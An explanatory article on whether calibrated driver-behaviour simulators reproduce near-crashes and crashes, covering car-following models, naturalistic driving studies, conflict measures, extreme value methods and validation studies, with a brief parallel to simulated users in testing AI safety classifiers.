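# Do calibrated driver simulators reproduce rare failures, and what does that mean for simulated users in AI safety tests?

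## What is a driver-behaviour simulator, and what does calibrating one involve?

A driver-behaviour simulator is software that predicts what a human driver would do next, given the road and the surrounding traffic. Traffic engineers have written the underlying models since the 1950s, mostly to study congestion, and now also use them to study safety. Safety devices such as automatic emergency brakes, or cameras that watch for a driver nodding off, are designed to catch failures that almost never happen. Engineers need examples of those failures to test the devices, but real examples are scarce, slow to collect and sometimes lethal, so they simulate the people involved and test the devices on simulated failures. Developers of AI systems have begun to do the same with their users. In both cases, the quality of the test depends on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

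### A driver in one formula

At the core of a simulator sits a driver model, a rule or learned program that outputs what a simulated driver does next. The simplest useful kind handles a single task, following the car ahead in one lane, and engineers call it a car-following model. One of the best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It needs three inputs: the car's own speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ (own speed minus the leader's speed). From these it gives an acceleration:

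$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates briskly at first and then less and less as the car nears the desired speed. The last term describes braking. It grows as the actual gap $s$ shrinks relative to the driver's desired gap $s^*$, which increases with speed and with closing speed. The parameters all have plain meanings, and Treiber and colleagues give typical values.

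| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | time gap to the car ahead | 1.6 s |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s and a minimum gap of 2 m. If the leader also holds 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero and $s^*$ is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The car does not settle at 32 m, though. At that distance the bracket comes to about −0.2, so the car eases off and drops back until the bracket reaches zero. Solving for that point gives the steady gap:

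$$s = \frac{32}{\sqrt{1-(20/30)^4}} \approx 36 \text{ m}$$

Suppose the leader slows suddenly to 15 m/s. The closing speed of 5 m/s adds about 45 m to $s^*$ (with $a$ and $b$ from the table), and the following car brakes firmly, at roughly 2.8 m/s², but well short of an emergency stop.

The squared term matters in emergencies. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and needs twice the comfortable braking to stop in time, the formula produces about four times the comfortable braking, which brings the situation back under control. Treiber and colleagues built the model to be free of accidents and list this among its advantages. It is an advantage for studying traffic jams, but it makes the model an odd starting point for studying crashes, since the simulated driver has no reaction time, never looks away and, as designed, never hits anything.

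Two older models appear almost as often. The Gipps model calculates the speed the driver would reach by accelerating freely and the highest speed from which the car could still stop safely if the car ahead braked, allowing for a reaction delay. It then uses the lower of the two. The Wiedemann model switches the driver between four regimes (driving freely, approaching, following and braking) as the gap and closing speed cross thresholds of human perception. Engineers use a traffic simulator to run many such drivers together on a road layout. Two examples are SUMO, a free, open-source simulator that began at the German Aerospace Center, and VISSIM, a commercial one built on Wiedemann's model.

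### Fitting the formula to real drivers

The formula doesn't describe any particular driver until its parameters have values. Calibration means choosing values that make the model's output match recorded driving. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) calibrated five models, including Gipps and the Intelligent Driver Model, with recordings from ordinary drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan.

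Radar on the front bumper measured the gap to the car ahead ten times a second. From these recordings, the researchers kept 56 trajectories from congested highway driving, just under two hours in all, in which one car followed the same leader without a break. They then replayed each one in software. The leader moved exactly as it had in reality while the model drove the car behind, and the researchers compared the simulated gap with the real one at every tenth of a second.

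Next they needed a single number for how far apart the two were. Hou and colleagues took the error in the gap as a fraction of the real gap, squared it, averaged over the $n$ time steps and took the root:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_i^{\text{model}}-s_i^{\text{real}}}{s_i^{\text{real}}}\right)^2}$$

An error of one metre therefore counts as 50% when the real gap is 2 m and as 5% when it is 20 m. Other studies measure the error in metres, or use the error in speed instead, and this choice affects which parameters fit best. In the last step, a genetic algorithm tried many sets of parameters, kept the better ones, altered them at random and repeated the process for 400 rounds.

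The fit improved a good deal, and the five models ended up with very similar errors. For the Intelligent Driver Model, the time gap rose from a published highway value of 0.97 s to 2.05 s. The desired speed came out at 40 m/s (144 km/h), although traffic averaged under 40 km/h. Presumably, driving in a jam doesn't show how fast people would like to go, so the search could set that parameter almost anywhere with little effect on the error.

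A good fit to the calibration data is weak evidence that a model will fit other trips, so careful studies also validate the model on trips left out of calibration. James (2019), in *The Development of a Holistic Approach to Modeling Driver Behavior*, calibrated the Gipps, Intelligent Driver and Wiedemann 99 models on freeway trips and compared calibration methods by ten-fold cross-validation. This procedure divides the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set.

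"Calibrated" can mean more than this, or much less. According to *Empirical Verification of Car-Following Parameters Using Naturalistic Driving Data on Freeway Segments* (2021), engineers typically tune a simulation until it matches overall figures such as speed, travel time or queues, and rarely check individual vehicles. A simulator can therefore be called calibrated even if nobody has compared a simulated driver with a real one.

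Calibration cannot add a behaviour that the model's formula lacks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Naturalistic Driving Data for the Analysis of Car-following Models* (2013) reports that when another car cuts in and leaves a short gap, real drivers tend to coast until the gap opens up again, whereas the model under study slowed down aggressively. Similarly, in one of Hou and colleagues' recordings, a driver changed lanes, ended up close behind another car and did not back off. When the leader braked, the driver had to brake hard. The simulated cars had already dropped back, so they slowed smoothly. All five models missed the risky part of the episode even after calibration, and this was in a data set that contained no crashes. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) points out that most driver models assume "nominal"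 behaviour, and calibrating them on ordinary trips does little to correct that assumption.

### What the recordings contain

Much of the evidence on real crashes and near-crashes comes from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's everyday trips. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) describe the first large collection in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, accelerometers, lane tracking, GPS and cameras covering five views. It recorded each car for 12 to 13 months and gave the drivers no special instructions. The data cover about two million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving by 241 people.

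In all that driving there were 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. In a near-crash, someone avoids a crash only by a rapid evasive action, as when a driver looks up from a phone, sees brake lights and stops a metre short. Incidents are milder events in which someone has to take avoiding action beyond normal driving, or passes extraordinarily close to something without reacting. Dingus and colleagues counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, so many of the crashes were minor. Of the 69 with complete data, 36 were low-force contacts or tyre strikes. Only five were police-reported crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, or roughly one for every 400,000 miles.

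The second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP2, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale between 2010 and 2013. It recorded about 3,400 drivers at six sites across the United States, using four camera views, forward radar, accelerometers and data from the car's own network. Participating cars covered 49.7 million miles, according to the National Academies Press. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes from 5.5 million trip files, while *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Such counts depend partly on how thoroughly analysts search the data. The study centres knew of only 188 crashes, none of them fatal or severe, because participants did not report the rest.

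A million hours of video was too much to watch, so analysts used software to flag suspicious moments, such as braking at 0.65 g or harder (about 6.4 m/s²), and then reviewed the footage. Dingus and colleagues tried to define a near-crash by numbers alone and concluded that it was not yet feasible, because the cars' movements in near-crashes were virtually identical to those in common, harmless situations. Trained reviewers therefore decide what counts as a near-crash in these data sets.

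### Measuring danger, and measuring a detector

No one reviews video of a simulation, so safety researchers rely on measures that a computer can calculate. The basic unit is the conflict, an encounter in which two road users would collide if neither changed course. A car turning left across the path of an oncoming van is in conflict with it if the van would reach the car before the car cleared the lane. Researchers usually identify conflicts by setting a threshold on one of two measures of time.

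Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the earlier example, a 36 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives about 7 seconds, which is comfortable. A 5 m gap closing at the same speed would give one second. The measure misses the danger of tailgating 5 m behind a car at exactly the same speed, because the gap is not closing and so there is no time-to-collision.

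Post-encroachment time works better when paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a pedestrian steps off a spot on a crossing and a car reaches that spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, whether or not anyone braked.

Across thousands of encounters, most values of either measure will be several seconds or more. The few short values form the tail, the rare and extreme part of the distribution. A crash is at the end of the tail, where the time reaches zero. A driver model can reproduce the common values accurately and still get the tail wrong.

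A detector is a component that must flag or stop events in the tail, such as an emergency brake or the software that picked suspicious moments out of the driving recordings. Its recall is the share of real failures it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Dingus and colleagues estimated that a well-tuned trigger for near-crashes could reach a recall of 71.9% with a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. Given 100 near-crashes and 10,000 harmless moments, that trigger would catch about 72 of the near-crashes and raise 2,020 false alarms.

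Recall is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Ordinary driving supplies plenty of harmless cases for measuring false alarms, but measuring recall requires failures, which are rare. If the test set were the five serious crashes in the 100-Car study, a single miss would lower an emergency brake's measured recall from 100% to 80%. Simulated drivers are supposed to supply more failures to test on.

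### The same problem with simulated users

AI developers have the same problem when they test a classifier that must flag conversations in which, say, a user is planning suicide. Such conversations are private and make up a small share of the total. So developers use simulated users, which are programs (usually language models) that play the human in a conversation with the AI system under test. These can act out the rare case as often as the test requires. A developer can compare a simulated user with real conversations, much as an engineer compares a driver model with recorded trips. But most real conversations are about everyday topics such as recipes, homework and code, and a close match on those is weak evidence that the simulated user writes like a person in crisis.

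## Why can a driver model match ordinary driving and still misstate near-crashes?

A driver model can pass every check on ordinary trips and still be badly wrong about emergencies. This can happen for four reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. Calibration averages the error over moments that are nearly all harmless. Many models are designed so that they cannot crash. The models' variables leave out the things that make people crash, such as a glance at a phone. And crashes are so rare that even the largest sets of recordings contain too few to fit a model to.

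### The average hides the tail

Suppose a researcher measures how long drivers take to brake after the car ahead slows down. In 99.9% of cases the driver is watching the road, and the reaction times follow a normal curve with a mean of 1.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.3 s. In the other 0.1% the driver is looking away, and the mean is 3.0 s with the same spread. These figures are invented for illustration. The researcher does not know that there are two groups and fits a single normal curve by matching the overall mean and variance:

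$$\text{mean} = 0.999 \times 1.0 + 0.001 \times 3.0 = 1.002 \text{ s}$$

$$\text{variance} = 0.3^2 + 0.999 \times 0.001 \times (3.0-1.0)^2 \approx 0.094 \text{ s}^2$$

The fitted standard deviation is therefore about 0.307 s, and the fit looks excellent almost everywhere.

| Reaction time | Actual share | Share under the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 s | 68.2% | 67.2% |
| under 1.5 s | 95.1% | 94.8% |
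| over 2.5 s | 0.095% | 0.00005% |

The two curves would look almost the same on a plot. But about 950 in a million reactions take longer than 2.5 s, while the fitted curve predicts about 0.5 in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 1,800. A car at 20 m/s travels 50 m in 2.5 s, so these slow reactions are the most likely to end in a crash. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because a single normal curve cannot represent a second group of drivers.

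Car-following calibration has the same weakness. Hou and colleagues used recordings with almost 70,000 time steps. If a model were typically wrong about the gap by 20%, but wrong by 100% during one three-second near-crash, those 30 time steps would raise the overall error from 20.0% to about 20.1%. When calibration searches for the lowest error, a slight improvement in everyday following can therefore reduce the error more than getting the near-crash right.

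The Full Velocity Difference Model includes a multiplier for how strongly a driver responds to the difference in speed from the car ahead, which matters in emergencies. The published value was 0.20. When Hou and colleagues calibrated the model on congested traffic, the multiplier fell to 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, because cars in a jam move at similar speeds and the term hardly affected the fit. The calibrated driver barely responds to how fast it is closing on the car in front. Hou and colleagues recommend calibrating this parameter separately on fast approaches, which were extremely scarce in their data.

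### Simulated drivers that cannot crash

The Intelligent Driver Model is not the only one designed to be free of accidents. Alms and colleagues, in a paper for the SUMO User Conference, explain that all of SUMO's models avoid collisions in normal traffic. The default model does so by keeping a gap that satisfies a safety condition, which amounts to

$$\text{gap} \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{V^2}{2b}$$

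where $v$ is the driver's own speed, $V$ the leader's speed, $b$ the braking rate and $\tau$ a time allowance for reacting. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and $\tau$ is 1 s, the gap has to be at least 20 m. Should the leader brake, the follower can always stop in time.

According to *Safety*, a page of the SUMO simulator's documentation, SUMO registers a "collision" whenever the gap between two cars falls below the following driver's minimum, 2.5 m by default, even if the cars never touch. This check is meant to expose faults in the car-following model. By default, SUMO then moves the following car to the next stretch of its route and continues the simulation. Users who want real collisions have to loosen the safety settings, for instance by letting drivers run red lights or overlook other vehicles with some probability. They must choose that probability themselves, and recordings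 of ordinary trips provide little evidence for what it should be.

Real drivers don't always keep to such margins. *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues, 2024) fitted the model to Dutch highway driving, filmed by drones or recorded in a driving simulator. The researchers then checked how often drivers stayed within the limits implied by their own fitted parameters. The median share of driving time spent within them was between 38% and 90%, depending on how hard the researchers assumed drivers could brake.

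*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly what collision-free design does to a safety test. The researchers put the same simulated automated vehicle into two sets of highway traffic. One was SUMO with the Intelligent Driver Model, calibrated on real driving in Michigan, and the other was a new environment built from about 8,200 hours of that driving. To build the new environment, they counted how often real drivers chose each acceleration for each combination of speed, gap and closing speed. The simulated drivers drew their actions from those frequencies, and lane changes worked in a similar way. The researchers then adjusted the frequencies so that small errors would not build up over a long run.

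The automated vehicle made 5 million drives of 400 m in each environment, or about 1.2 million miles. It had no accidents in SUMO and 276 in the data-driven environment.

The absence of accidents in SUMO is an artefact of the simulator. By the usual statistical rule, no accidents in 5 million runs would put the accident rate below about 6 in 10 million runs with 95% confidence. In the other environment, the same vehicle's accident rate was about 90 times that limit. More runs in SUMO would only have made the wrong estimate look more certain. The automated vehicle used the Intelligent Driver Model, which is designed never to crash, with a companion rule for changing lanes. It still crashed when the surrounding drivers behaved more like people.

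Yan and colleagues validated their environment on speeds, gaps and the frequency of lane changes, but had no real crash rate to compare it with, so the figure of 276 may be wrong. (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a later model that researchers did check against crash records.) The simulated rate of one accident per 4,500 miles is about five times the rate in the 100-Car study, which counted even tyre strikes, though the vehicles and roads were different. Some design choices could raise the number. For example, simulated drivers couldn't brake harder than 4 m/s², whereas analysts of the SHRP2 recordings used 6.4 m/s² to flag suspicious moments. Others could lower it, since the environment switched to the Intelligent Driver Model in any situation missing from the data, and those are the rarest situations.

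The experiment also doesn't isolate collision-free design as the cause of the missing accidents. The calibrated SUMO traffic matched ordinary driving poorly too. Its speeds and gaps fell within a much narrower range than real ones, which may explain some of the missing accidents.

### Causes with no variable in the model

A typical car-following model has no input for where the driver is looking, or whether they are falling asleep or pressing the brake too gently. Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, cite an estimate that distraction accounts for 30% of police-reported crashes in the United States. They also point out that standard simulators leave out accidents in which nobody was on a collision course until someone made a mistake, such as drifting into oncoming traffic.

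Hou and colleagues could see some of these missing causes because their cars had cameras facing the road and the cabin. They reviewed video of the moments when models and drivers disagreed most, and found that distractions such as mobile phones explained some of the disagreements. The models kept tracking the car ahead while the real driver was attending to something else. Because the review covered only selected moments from under two hours of driving, we can't use it to estimate how much of the total error distraction explains. The researchers kept the recordings of distracted drivers in the data. They excluded three others, in which drivers had anticipated that a car in the next lane would merge, because none of the models receives information about adjacent lanes.

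Adding random noise to a model, a common remedy, does not supply the missing causes. Yan and colleagues' version of the Intelligent Driver Model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² to the acceleration. If the noise is redrawn ten times a second, it mostly cancels out, typically changing the car's speed by about 0.13 m/s after two seconds. A lapse of attention is dangerous because it persists. If a driver looks away for the same two seconds while the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the cars end up closing at 8 m/s.

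Dangerous conditions also tend to occur together. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) criticise simulators for varying physical conditions independently. Suppose roads are slippery 10% of the time and visibility is poor 10% of the time. A simulator that varies them independently will produce both together 1% of the time. If the same rain causes both, they could coincide almost 10% of the time. A simulator can therefore reproduce each condition at the right frequency and still make the dangerous combination far too rare.

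Driver models have this gap partly because researchers know too little about driver error. In *Probabilistic Safety Analysis Using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018), Azevedo, Cardoso and Ben-Akiva attribute the neglect of safety in traffic simulation to weak models of how drivers perceive, decide and make errors. Researchers have since built models that add such errors, but they need data on rare events to set how often each error occurs.

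### Too few crashes to fit

Crashes are so rare per mile driven that they provide little data. The first three rows below use the 100-Car counts, and the last uses the 2023 U.S. figure that Li and colleagues give, 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles.

| Event | Miles per event | Miles needed for 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| near-crash | 2,600 | 260,000 |
| crash of any kind, including tyre strikes | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
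| police-reported crash with an injury or airbag deployment | 400,000 | 40 million |
| death | 79 million | 7.9 billion |

Even 100 events would let researchers estimate a rate only to within about 10%, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. With the five serious crashes in the 100-Car study, the estimate is good only to within about 45%. At the national fatality rate, we would expect less than one death in SHRP2's 49.7 million miles. Fitting a model of how drivers behave in the seconds before a crash takes more data than estimating a rate, because researchers need enough crashes at different speeds, in different weather and with different kinds of driver error.

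Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and show why it also hampers models that learn from data. Such a model improves by averaging, over many examples, a signal for how its parameters should change. Suppose that only a share $\rho$ of the examples is safety-critical, and that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the average signal but plenty of noise. If the noise is equally strong in both kinds of example, then

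$$\sigma^2_{\text{all examples}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical examples only}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimated signal. With one critical example in a million, counting the ordinary ones makes the variance at least a million times larger.

One remedy is to train only on the critical examples, but researchers must first decide which examples are critical. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone would not be enough, because a model must also learn from cases in which a vehicle narrowly avoided one. The 100-Car data contain about nine near-crashes for every crash, which makes near-crashes an attractive substitute when crash data are scarce.

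### From near-misses to crashes: extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any yet observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of a small family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A researcher can therefore fit one of those curves to the recorded extremes and use it to estimate the probability of a more extreme event.

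In traffic, the extremes are conflicts and the worse event is a crash. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways of choosing the extremes. With block maxima, researchers divide the recording into equal periods and keep the most dangerous encounter from each. With peaks over threshold, they keep every encounter beyond a set limit, such as a time-to-collision below 1.5 s. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses peaks over threshold and treats a time-to-collision of zero as a crash.

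Let $x$ be how far an encounter's time-to-collision falls below the 1.5 s limit. The fitted curve gives the share of conflicts that go further than $x$:

$$P(X > x) = \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ sets its shape. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the probability is zero beyond a finite point. A crash corresponds to $x = 1.5$ s. With an illustrative scale of 0.15 s, small changes in shape have the following effect.

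| Shape $\xi$ | Conflicts with time-to-collision under 1.2 s | Crashes predicted per 100,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11% | 0 |
| 0 | 14% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 98 |

The three curves are similar where there are data but differ greatly at the crash point. With 100 recorded conflicts, the standard error in $\xi$ is itself about 0.1, so one could hardly tell the rows apart using those data. The middle row is at least plausible. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, cite Swedish research from the 1980s that estimated on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts.

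*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method needs no fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes and that researchers can apply it without waiting years for accident records. Its results have been mixed. Davis and colleagues report that Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to post-encroachment times filmed at intersections and predicted crash frequencies in line with the real ones at some sites. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* mentions a later study of freeway lane changes with relatively high prediction error. In an early attempt using instrumented cars, Campbell and others estimated the probability of a crash as zero.

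More conflicts would narrow the uncertainty about the shape of the tail. They would not test the assumption underneath, which *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states openly: collisions are the most extreme cases of conflicts. If so, crashes and near-misses come from the same process, and the curve can run smoothly from one to the other. Davis and colleagues show what happens otherwise. Let $y$ measure how close an encounter comes to a crash, with a crash whenever $y$ falls below $y_c$, and suppose there are two kinds of driving:

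$$P(\text{crash}) = P(y<y_c \mid \text{normal})\,P(\text{normal}) + P(y<y_c \mid \text{close call})\,P(\text{close call})$$

Observations of normal driving can reveal only the first term. The reaction-time example has the same structure. A tail fitted to attentive drivers' reaction times will describe quite accurately how rarely those drivers take 2.5 s to react, but it will give no information about drivers who were looking away.

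### Do near-crashes and crashes have the same causes?

The main case for treating near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes comes from Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), who analysed the 100-Car data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. They required that the two kinds of event have the same or similar causes and that their frequencies rise and fall together. They found no contributing factor that appeared in crashes but never in near-crashes. The second requirement held up fairly well, as each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23% higher frequency of crashes. They also acknowledged that frequency data can test for a shared cause only indirectly.

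The best evidence on the other side comes from the same study, where drivers in conflicts with a vehicle ahead reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. The definitions explain part of this contrast, since a near-crash requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre by someone. Even so, the driver did not react in most of these crashes. Astarita and Giofré quote a similar warning from Tarko and others about using hard braking as a sign of danger, since some drivers brake hard to avoid a crash, while others crash because they fail to brake.

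Guo and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for their purpose, finding which factors raise crash risk. That seems reasonable. Adding near-crashes to the analysis consistently made risk factors look weaker than crashes alone did, but it also made the estimates more precise, so a factor that still stood out was probably a real danger. The argument does not apply to driver models, because a model fitted to those 377 near-crashes would learn only from drivers who reacted and would have no examples of the failure behind most of the crashes.

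Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) applied extreme value methods to the same 100-Car data in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*. They found a "severe discrepancy" between near-crashes in which the driver's car almost struck the one ahead and crashes in which it did. They attributed this partly to the crashes, which they concluded had little relevance to improving safety. About half of the crashes in the data were low-force contacts or tyre strikes, so the discrepancy is weaker evidence against using near-crashes to study crashes than it first appears.

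Severity may explain some of the disagreement. Near-crashes range from mild scares to misses by centimetres. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, note that near-crashes leave no damage or injury to measure and that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), published by the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, compared 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes, rated by severity, with crashes from the same study. It found near-crashes useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left their validity for the most extreme crashes, where a substitute is most needed, to future research.

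Extrapolating from conflicts to crashes is even riskier in simulation. In Davis and colleagues' analysis, the share of conflicts that become crashes depends on how well drivers evade them. Simulated drivers who always brake in time can still produce many short times-to-collision, and fitting a curve to those times will give a crash rate. That rate would describe drivers who never look away, even if the simulated conflicts matched those researchers count at real junctions.

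## What happened when simulated conflicts were compared with real ones?

Researchers have compared simulated conflicts with crash records and with conflicts observed on real roads. After calibration, the simulated totals usually rise and fall with the real ones. The match is worse for unexpected manoeuvres, and a simulation can have serious errors even when its totals are good. One researcher mapped the conflicts at signalised intersections and found that many of the simulated ones were in the wrong places.

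### How the software counts conflicts

Most of these studies use the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a free program developed for the U.S. Federal Highway Administration. The "surrogate" is the conflict, which stands in for a crash. A separate traffic simulator, such as VISSIM, simulates the drivers and produces the trajectories (the position and speed of every vehicle, about ten times a second). SSAM then searches the trajectories for conflicts.

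The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes how the program, SSAM, finds conflicts. At each time step, it projects every vehicle 1.5 s ahead at its current speed, along the path the vehicle will take in the simulation. If two projected vehicles overlap, they are in conflict. SSAM then shortens the projection by a tenth of a second at a time until they no longer overlap, which gives the time-to-collision. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 6 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s. The rear car would gain 7.5 m in 1.5 s, so the two overlap, and SSAM records a conflict with a time-to-collision of about 1.2 s. It also tracks the post-encroachment time and classifies the conflict as rear-end, lane-change or crossing.

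Although simulators are designed to prevent crashes, cars in the 2008 tests sometimes drove straight through each other, for instance when one had stopped halfway through a lane change. The researchers treated these events as simulator faults and removed them, so the study assessed crash risk without using any simulated crashes. When comparing road designs, they also removed conflicts at very low speed. Together, the two kinds of event made up about 80% of what SSAM had recorded in some of those simulations.

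### Eighty-three intersections and their insurance records

For the main test, the researchers modelled 83 four-way signalised intersections in British Columbia, using VISSIM's default car-following settings. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each intersection and compared the average number of conflicts with at least three years of crash records from the province's insurer.

Intersections with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes. The rank correlation was 0.463, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the rank correlation between daily traffic and crashes was higher, at 0.788. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 summary of the work, conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections, while models based on traffic volume accounted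 for 68%.

The comparison with traffic volume matters because volume is one of the simulator's inputs. More cars produce more conflicts and more crashes, so we would expect simulated conflicts to correlate somewhat with real crashes even if the simulated drivers behaved nothing like real ones. If the conflicts had predicted crashes better than traffic volume did, that would be good evidence that the simulated driving adds something, but they predicted them worse. The simulation was at a disadvantage because it covered only the morning peak. Daily traffic was 20 times peak-hour traffic at some intersections and 51 times at others, and the researchers expected better results from simulating more representative traffic.

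Crossing conflicts, such as a left turn in front of an oncoming car, were the exception. The simulation produced too few of them, and they were not significantly correlated with real crashes. The settings for turning drivers may be part of the reason. VISSIM's drivers accept a 3 s gap in oncoming traffic by default, which caused many simulated crashes, so the researchers raised the gap to 5 s, plus half a second for each additional lane to cross. A driver who always waits for a 5 s gap will rarely come within 1.5 s of a collision, so the change that removed the crashes probably removed many near-misses too.

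### Calibrating to real conflicts

Simulated drivers with default settings are easy to criticise, so later researchers calibrated them first. In *Identifying if VISSIM simulation model and SSAM provide reasonable estimates* (2013), Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 80 hours of traffic and conflict data at ten signalised intersections. They calibrated VISSIM in two stages, adjusted SSAM's thresholds, and fitted equations that predict the number of real conflicts from the number of simulated ones.

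| Type of conflict | Average error of the predictions |
|---|---|
| all | 18% |
| rear-end | 20% |
| crossing | 31% |
| lane-change | 38% |

These errors remained after the equations had corrected for any consistent over- or undercounting. The simulation poorly predicted conflicts caused by unexpected manoeuvres, such as illegal lane changes. *Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures* (Hong and Abbas, 2025) attributes this criticism to VISSIM's inability to break traffic laws as real drivers do. *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study of an arterial road in South Korea, which concluded that VISSIM represents speeds and flows well but lacks the detail needed for safety analysis.

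In *Using VISSIM simulation model and Surrogate Safety Assessment Model*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2013) applied a two-stage calibration to freeway merge areas. It cut the average error in the number of conflicts from 78.1% to 33.4%, a clear improvement but still a large error. At a site with 60 real conflicts, a typical error would fall from about 47 conflicts to about 20. The errors for rear-end and lane-change conflicts fell by similar amounts.

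### The right number in the wrong place

All these comparisons concern the number of conflicts. Essa's 2015 thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Calibration and validation of traffic microsimulation models for safety evaluation*, also examined where they happen. The thesis, part of which Essa published with Tarek Sayed, used 60 hours of video recorded over two days at a signalised intersection. Computer-vision software tracked the vehicles and identified rear-end conflicts, recording the time-to-collision and location of each.

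Essa calibrated the simulation in two steps. The first step matched the speeds drivers wanted to travel at and the pattern in which cars arrived at the lights, so that the average delay was realistic. In the second, a genetic algorithm adjusted the parameters that most affected conflicts, to bring the simulated conflicts closer to the filmed ones. This is more direct than fitting a driver model to everyday gaps and speeds, because it fits the conflicts themselves.

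Calibration produced a good correlation between simulated and real conflicts in both simulators that Essa tested, VISSIM and PARAMICS. Parameters calibrated at one location also gave better correlations at other locations than the default settings did. However, Hong and Abbas read the related journal article as showing that only a few parameters transfer. The correlation was strongest at higher values of time-to-collision, where conflicts are milder, whereas for safety one would want it to be strongest for severe conflicts.

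Essa then drew heat maps of the conflicts and found major differences between the real and simulated locations in both simulators. Essa concludes that, despite the good correlation, neither simulator captures the mechanism behind real conflicts.

The location of the conflicts is a tougher test than their number, because the algorithm adjusted parameters to better match the number and nothing in the procedure required the conflicts to occur in the right places. Hong and Abbas show how easy it can be to match a number. They put the Intelligent Driver Model into a VISSIM simulation of roads in Blacksburg, Virginia, and ran it 84 times with different values for 11 inputs. In the 11 runs they list, rear-end conflicts ranged from 34 to 2,492. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and adjusted the inputs until the model predicted 281 crossing, 272 rear-end and 56 lane-change conflicts,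 against targets of 280, 270 and 55. Because they could adjust 11 inputs to match only three numbers, the close match is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. They left testing the result on other roads to future research.

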